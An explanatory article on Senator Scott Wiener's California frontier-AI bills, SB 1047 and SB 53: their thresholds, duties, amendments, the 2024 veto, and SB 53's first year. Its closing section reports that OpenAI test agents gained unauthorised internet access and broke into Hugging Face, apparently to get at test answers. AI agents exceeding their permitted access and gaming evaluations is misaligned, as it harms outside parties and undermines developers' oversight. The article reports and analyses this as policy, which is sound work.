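# Scott Wiener and California's frontier AI laws, SB 1047 and SB 53

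## Who is Scott Wiener, and how did he come to write a frontier AI bill?

Scott Wiener is a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote two California bills on the most advanced AI models, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. He practised law for fifteen years, nearly ten of them as a deputy city attorney, then sat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and won his Senate seat in 2016, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Condensed Bio*. He is best known for his work on housing, but he also wrote SB 822, the 2018 net neutrality law that requires internet providers in California to treat all traffic alike. When Albergotti asked him why a state should regulate AI, Wiener cited that law, saying California had stepped in because the federal government had failed on net neutrality (*California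 leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, 2024). In November 2026 San Francisco's voters elected him to succeed Nancy Pelosi in the US House of Representatives, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026), and he takes office in January 2027.

Wiener called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Under SB 1047, a developer that skipped safety testing could have faced legal action if something went badly wrong. SB 53 mainly requires developers to tell the public and the state what they are doing about severe risks.

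### Frontier models and training compute

Both bills apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The term has no fixed technical meaning. The law firm Akin Gump's *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which defines them as large models that can do many kinds of tasks and are more capable than the best existing models. That definition works in conversation but is hard to enforce, because a developer cannot know in advance whether a model will meet it.

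Legislators wanted something they could count, and they chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Both bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A computing cluster that just met SB 1047's definition of a large cluster could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, it would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26.

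The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for SB 1047's first hearing, gives Wiener's reasons for basing the bill's threshold on training compute. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with compute, although performance on any single task is harder to forecast. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations, and tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Models beyond 10^26 might have such capabilities, and only testing could rule that out. The high cost of compute also made it a practical measure. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* put the cost of a 10^26 training run at more than $100 million, so the threshold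 excluded start-ups.

A computing threshold is still a crude proxy. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year, and that a small model in the wrong hands can be more dangerous than a large one. Wiener's own figures partly support the first complaint. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office in September 2023, cited an estimate that the computation behind the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade. At that pace, computation grows tenfold in about eleven months. The early text of SB 1047 therefore also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but the committee's staff found this clause unclear because it did not specify who would choose the benchmarks. In the findings of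 SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature later conceded the second complaint, accepting that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

### How a California bill becomes law

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and its sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes or formally backs it. Sponsors often help write the text and then lobby for it. In Congress, by contrast, a bill's sponsor is a legislator.

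A bill goes first to the committees that deal with its subject, next to an appropriations committee that looks at its cost, and then to a vote of the full house. The other house repeats the process. Members can amend the text along the way, and if the second house changes it, the first must vote again to approve the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

Amendments changed SB 53 substantially as it moved through the legislature. Wiener introduced it in January 2025 as a bare statement of intent, preserved in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). He then added whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, the two least disputed parts of SB 1047. Three Senate committees passed the bill without a vote against, and the full Senate approved it by 37 to 0 on 28 May. Legislators added the duty to publish safety frameworks only later, in the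 Assembly, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly passed this much more substantial bill by 45 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate approved it the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

SB 1047 had a rougher passage through the legislature. The heading of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists six amendments between 20 March and 5 June 2024 alone. The bill went to the governor after a final Senate vote of 29 to 9.

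### The dinners and SB 294

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that people he trusted in San Francisco had approached him to talk about AI safety. Some worked at AI labs and others had founded start-ups. At a series of dinners and salons, they told him what they were building and what worried them about it. They complained that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs, and they wanted to explore a policy instead.

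He told Albergotti that by February 2024 he had spent nearly a year in such meetings, so they would have begun in the spring of 2023. The worry was already public by then. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

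Wiener's first bill followed in September 2023. SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, outlined a system in which frontier AI companies would tell the state which risks they tested for, how they planned to improve the tests, and what they would do if a test showed signs of danger. A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits where it saw a need. Developers that failed to take proper precautions would be liable for the harm. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. The bill also outlined CalCompute, a public computing cluster in the state's universities for researchers and small firms that could not afford their own.

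SB 294 could not have become law that year. It was an intent bill, a declaration of what the Legislature means to do later, and Wiener introduced it to invite comment at the end of the session, too late for a bill to pass. TIME reported that the text ran to less than three pages and did not specify how much computing power would trigger the duties. Wiener also left open whether companies or individual employees should be liable. He admitted to the magazine that no state agency could have enforced such a law the next day. The plan was to have the details ready by January.

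### Drafting SB 1047

By Wiener's account, the invitation drew little response. He told Frazier and colleagues that he texted a link to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike the bill, and that "you could hear a pin drop." He also sent out a draft before introducing SB 1047. Some recipients did not reply, and others called it reasonable but later opposed it.

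Wiener was answering critics who, during the fight over SB 1047, had accused him of working in secret and listening to only one side of the safety debate. His defence is hard to check because he would not say who had received the draft. But it fits what he told Albergotti in February 2024, before the fight began. He said then that he had discussed the bill with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had changed it after comments from people who leaned towards accelerationism, the view that AI development should go ahead with few restraints. Wiener therefore has the better argument about who was consulted, but the critics have a stronger case about who did the writing, since much of the drafting help came from organisations already committed to AI safety.

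Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, with Senators Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern as coauthors. The new bill kept most of the sketch, including the compute trigger, the safety plans, the identity checks by cloud companies, liability and CalCompute. The sketch had given no number for the compute trigger. SB 1047 took one from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener said that his bill drew heavily on the order, according to KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills*. He went further than Biden by attaching duties of testing and precaution to a threshold that had triggered only reporting.

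The bill's early reception was mild. Wiener told Albergotti that he had braced himself for people to yell at him, but that more people seemed angry about another of his bills, which would have put speed limiters in new cars. By mid-March, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group with funding from Amazon, Apple and others, had condemned the AI bill as a "blow to competition," though Wiener later remembered the first three months as near silence.

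### The sponsors and advisers

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, had the largest say in drafting the rules for developers, according to POLITICO's Eric He (2024) in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, spoke for the fund on the bill, which he presented as a way for the state to adopt the industry's own best practices against the worst risks while giving academics and start-ups better access to AI.

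Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group, worked mostly on CalCompute, the bill's public computing programme. Its director, Teri Olle, was more concerned about concentration in the AI industry than about catastrophe. A start-up with access to a public cluster could build a model without a technology giant's approval, and she hoped this would keep alive the "lore of the scrappy garage startup." Her group's involvement helps explain why a safety bill included CalCompute.

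Encode Justice, a coalition of about 1,000 high school and college students founded by Sneha Revanur, did much of the lobbying. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, thought young people had the same kind of moral standing on AI that they had earned on climate, and that legislators would find them hard to ignore. Gandhi said the sponsors had discussed provisions on election interference and a right for individuals to sue, but left them out to concentrate on the gravest harms, in a form they thought politically reasonable. Aiming at models that did not yet exist may also have made the bill more politically acceptable, since it would not affect any product already on the market.

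It is harder to establish who else shaped the text. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted SB 1047, but he did not say which of them drafted it. For SB 294, his office identified one outside adviser, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, argued that clear company policies for spotting and responding to early signs of dangerous capabilities could remove most of the risk with little harm to innovation. This proposal is close to the core of SB 294. The public record contains little about Wiener's own staff, and his office named no aide when it announced either bill.

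Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode, returned as sponsors for SB 53, while the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed the new sponsors but gave no reason for the change, and the Action Fund is not among the bill's several dozen listed supporters. The Secure AI Project made a more modest case than the 2024 sponsors had. In a letter with a coalition of technology equity groups, it told legislators that SB 53 would require very little of large developers beyond what they were already doing voluntarily.

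## What would SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and prepare to shut them down. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), would have left each developer to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, without advance approval from any official. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose carelessness led to harm.

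### Covered models and critical harm

The bill applied to covered models. Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. Models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did this fine-tuning became the new model's developer and took on a developer's duties.

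From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the bill's compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation. Because a model had to exceed both, some models would have fallen outside the bill as computing got cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, a model trained with only slightly more than 10^26 operations would no longer have been covered.

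The developer's main duties concerned critical harm, which took four forms:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
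- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeated a textbook's account of nerve agents would not have made its developer responsible for an attack. It also excluded harms where the model was only one part of larger software and had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the damage.

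### The developer's duties

Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity that took account of sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, stopping the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. And it had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed the protocol. The developer had to publish the protocol, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety or trade secrets or to comply with confidentiality law, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

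Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model, and could have used it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

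From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, but only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Such incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work), a failure of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested.

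The bill would have required companies that ran large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what the computing power was for, and be able to shut it off. It would also have protected employees, contractors, and unpaid safety advisers from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, even if the employer had broken no law and the dangerous model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

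A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's safety guidance and its regulations on thresholds and audits. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the open-source community and one from the AI industry, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The bill kept only a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which a consortium would have designed if the Legislature funded the work.

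### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could have sued developers for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. The harm did not have to meet the bill's definition of "critical harm." For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

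The first penalty in this example would have equaled only 4% of the damage from a cyberattack that just met the bill's definition of critical harm. But the attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, without a cap. For a breach that hadn't hurt or threatened anyone, such as a failure to publish the protocol, the main remedy would have been a court order to comply.

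### How the bill changed

The Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*. The most important changes concerned how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe.

In the spring of 2024, the bill would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model. A developer could do so only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, which was hard to judge before the model existed. Otherwise, it would have faced the full set of safety duties. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's newsletter, attacked the requirement as the bill passed its first committee.

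By June the standard was "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes. The committee also removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe in advance, so every covered model carried the same duties. In August "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance," which had sounded closer to a guarantee. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court asks what a careful company would have done in the same position. A court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, though the comparison would not have settled the case. A company that followed industry practice would have had a fair defence, even if the whole industry was doing too little.

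The August amendments also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and charged them fees, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047*. They removed the requirement that executives certify compliance under penalty of perjury, limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models. One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026.

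Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for several of these concessions in a July letter. It argued that the state should hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than prescribe safety practices in advance, and it opposed the new office. Wiener dropped the office but only partly met the first request, because the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributed the amendments more broadly to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers.

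### Supporters and opponents

The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton, who had left Google the year before, said in a statement published by Wiener's office that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth." Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, backed the bill in late August. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in its favour. Some of them were disagreeing with their employers, since OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

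The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the industry's main trade groups also opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start the modern era of AI, argued in *Fortune* that it would damage academic research and open-source development.

Many of the opponents were Democrats. In a letter on 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren and including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi issued a separate statement the next day, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed."

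In July, Anthropic declined to support the bill unless Wiener amended it. On 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. Supporters often counted the letter as an endorsement, though Amodei had not endorsed the bill.

### The arguments

The most heated dispute was over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Li and others feared that developers would have to build in a "kill switch," and that no company would release its weights if it remained liable for what others did with them. The Assembly committee replied that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, and the final text is clear on this. The liability concern was better founded. Before release, a developer had to consider how others might modify its model, including by removing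 its safeguards. If the model was safe only with those safeguards in place, the developer might have had reason not to publish the weights at all. Supporters thought that was the right result for a model that could help build a weapon, since nobody can recall weights after release.

The bill was also loosely drafted on this point. It extended many duties to "derivatives" of a covered model, but it defined a fine-tuned derivative as one that had used less than the compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded copies fine-tuned for less, even though cheap fine-tuning is a common way to remove safeguards. A court might have treated the wording as a drafting error, but developers could not have relied on either reading.

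Investors and founders argued that the bill would hurt start-ups. Its cost thresholds would have exempted nearly all start-ups from the duties it placed on developers, and the committee pointed out that only the Legislature could lower the $100 million figure. Critics had a stronger case about indirect effects, because many start-ups build on open-weight models from larger companies and would have been harmed if those companies had become more cautious about releasing them.

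Opponents also objected to making developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications of AI rather than the underlying general-purpose technology, much as they regulate how people use electric motors. Wiener answered that negligence law already allowed people to sue a careless developer, and that SB 1047 mostly spelled out what care involved. His answer became stronger once the bill used the standard of reasonable care, but it is still incomplete because the bill added duties that ordinary negligence law does not contain, including the audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

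The members of Congress objected that the bill focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes while AI was already causing harm through misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. They also thought the science of testing models was too immature to write into law. Supporters could not point to a disaster, and the committee itself described the bill's targets as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." It defended the bill by saying that the tests largely matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the companies already claimed to follow. If so, the bill would mostly have turned voluntary practices into legal obligations before anyone knew how well they worked.

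Finally, CalChamber considered AI safety a matter for federal rather than state law. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener in August that national security risks in particular called for federal rules, and that a state law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener said he would also have preferred a federal law but did not expect Congress to pass one. Under his bill, developers would have had to consider federal guidance, and its requirements would not have applied where federal law preempted them. The fear of conflicting state laws was reasonable, but the practical alternative at the time was to rely on the companies' voluntary commitments.

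### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May 2024, before the opposition was fully organised. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Seven Democrats voted against it and two Republicans voted for it. CalMatters (2024) reported 48 to 15, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave 49 to 15, perhaps because members can change their votes after the first count. The Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to the California Legislature's record, although Wiener's office had announced 29 to 9.

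Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting to its design. In his message to the Senate, he rejected two of the opponents' main arguments (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom argued first that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill did have this gap. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would still have excluded a cheap model trained to design pathogens. Closing the gap would have required a broader bill, which would have burdened the start-ups and researchers that the minimum protected. Newsom did not explain how he would have balanced wider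 coverage against that burden.

He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is only partly right. The developer of a covered model would have owed the same protocol and audits however its customers used the model. But the bill set no separate standards for basic functions, and it placed no duties on an ordinary business just for using the model. The ban on release depended on the risk of critical harm. Wiener chose to regulate the model rather than its uses because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee them all.

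Newsom's third complaint was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and did not adapt to the technology. He did not address the bill's annual revisions, which had to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. His complaint was stronger on the starting threshold, which Wiener had borrowed from Biden's order, because no experiment had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations. But the threshold only determined which models developers had to test, and the tests were meant to supply the evidence.

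Newsom did not mention open-weight models in his veto message, although he had said at a conference less than two weeks earlier that the bill might have a chilling effect on the open-source community. The message may therefore omit some of his reasons for the veto.

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations." In his view, Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be amended. Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Olle blamed the technology industry's influence.

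The Legislature needed a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, which was enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short, and the deadline passed without an override. Wiener said he would work with the expert group that Newsom was convening on frontier models and return to the subject in the next session.

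## What does SB 53 require, and how has it worked?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise him on what a better law might contain. Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

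### The working group's report

The group published its final report in June 2025 and called its approach "trust, but verify." It argued that the state should let AI companies design their own safety practices, because they know the most about their own models, but should also make them disclose their evidence and give outsiders ways to check it. The group cited the tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

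The group's main recommendations, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised them, were public disclosure of risks and safeguards, independent evaluation, and an incident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for everyone else. The group also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, since a company can ignore its own safety policy without doing anything illegal. It advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines.

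Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on this advice and announced the changes on 9 July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The bill now required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents within 15 days and, from 2030, undergo independent audits.

Wiener departed from the report on one point, by reserving SB 53's main duties for companies with high revenue. The group had warned against using company size to decide who is covered, because small firms can build powerful and risky models, and it gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the warning back to Wiener, although following it would have placed heavier duties on start-ups.

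### What the law requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages. Because SB 53 dropped SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million, falling computing prices will not take models out of its scope. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

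Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
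- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if the model has them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. A company can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons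 within 30 days.

This means each company writes rules that the state can then enforce against it. A developer that promises a great deal takes on more legal risk than one that promises little, so developers have an incentive to promise little. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets that incentive, because customers, researchers and legislators can compare them. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

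Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report contains mainly basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The public cannot see these summaries. They matter because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a transparency report is due only at release.

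Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The office can accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The penalties apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face them. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused harm would have been at least $10 million.

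SB 53 keeps CalCompute as a plan that again depends on funding from the Legislature. If the Legislature provides it, a 14-member consortium is to report by 1 January 2027.

SB 53 omits several of SB 1047's central provisions. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, to take reasonable care against catastrophe, or to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also does not require third-party audits or identity checks on large customers of computing clusters. Instead of creating a board with power to change the thresholds, it has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the Legislature each year.

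### The late amendments and the final votes

Some of these gaps date from the last weeks of the session. The version the committee approved in July 2025 set a revenue threshold of $100 million, required audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. By 5 September, Wiener had raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. He had also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that caused harm, and made developers' assessments of internal use confidential. The committee's staff attributed the changes to opponents' concerns and called the resulting bill "very light-touch."

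Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047 in 2024, was the only frontier developer to register support for SB 53. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates," and argued that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on their voluntary safety work.

OpenAI, Meta and the large venture capital firms do not appear on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI opposed the law. In August 2025, the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they met federal or European ones, and the law's clause on federal incident reporting partly meets this request. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs liked some of the provisions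 for start-ups but objected that the law still regulated how companies develop AI.

Trade groups were more openly hostile. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further, complaining that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before being penalized, but Wiener did not agree to this.

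According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed SB 53 59 to 7 on 12 September, a week after the last amendments. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### The whistleblower dispute

The sharpest criticism of the compromise concerned protections for employees who report danger. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) argued that technology industry lobbying had weakened the whole bill. Three months later, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argued more narrowly that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualified for protection.

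The law's text largely supports that charge. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger is not covered. The late amendments removed contractors, so the law also leaves out many of the outside testers that companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid safety advisers.

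Employees who do qualify can report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

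Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law. SB 53 made that older law more useful, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, and any employee can report it. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that the framework does not address may have no protection. The working group had wanted legislators to consider this situation.

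### The first year

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies are complying. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office's first annual summary of incidents, which will not name companies, is not due until January 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local.

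In February, a watchdog group made the first public accusation of a violation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. The dispute showed how enforcement could work, with an outsider comparing a company's published promises with its conduct and reporting any mismatch to the state. But an outsider cannot impose a penalty or demand internal records, so the accusation has force only if the attorney general pursues it.

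In November the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to implementing the law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, judged SB 53 a "critical first step" that is valuable mainly for the evidence it produces for later policy. Disclosure is meant to ease the choice between legislating early, which may lock in rules that do not work, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed. They found that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also identified choices that the law leaves to its implementers, such as how detailed a framework needs to be and how officials should sort incident reports.

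This is the best argument for the compromise, though it comes from people close to the compromise. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, co-wrote the guide and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author now works at the emergency office.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing internally had gained unauthorised access to the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

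Wiener told the same outlet that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because there were several ways to trigger the bill. The two definitions differ as follows.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested; theft or escape of model weights; critical failure of controls; unauthorised use to cause critical harm | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring |
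| Link to severe harm | Every event must demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | Deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Evaluations | No exemption | Exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |

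The case easily fits SB 1047's list of events, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and OpenAI's controls had failed. The bill's duties began before training, so they could cover models OpenAI had not released. The models would also have had to exceed the bill's compute and cost thresholds, which a leading developer's newest systems probably would.

The condition about risk is harder to meet. The relevant kind of critical harm was at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight. Wiener could argue that hundreds of agents breaking into another company, without their developer noticing, plainly raised the chance of such damage. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were after the answers to a test, that the damage was small, and that the episode revealed an existing danger rather than increasing it. Wiener's claim is plausible, but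 the text does not settle it, and no court ever interpreted the condition.

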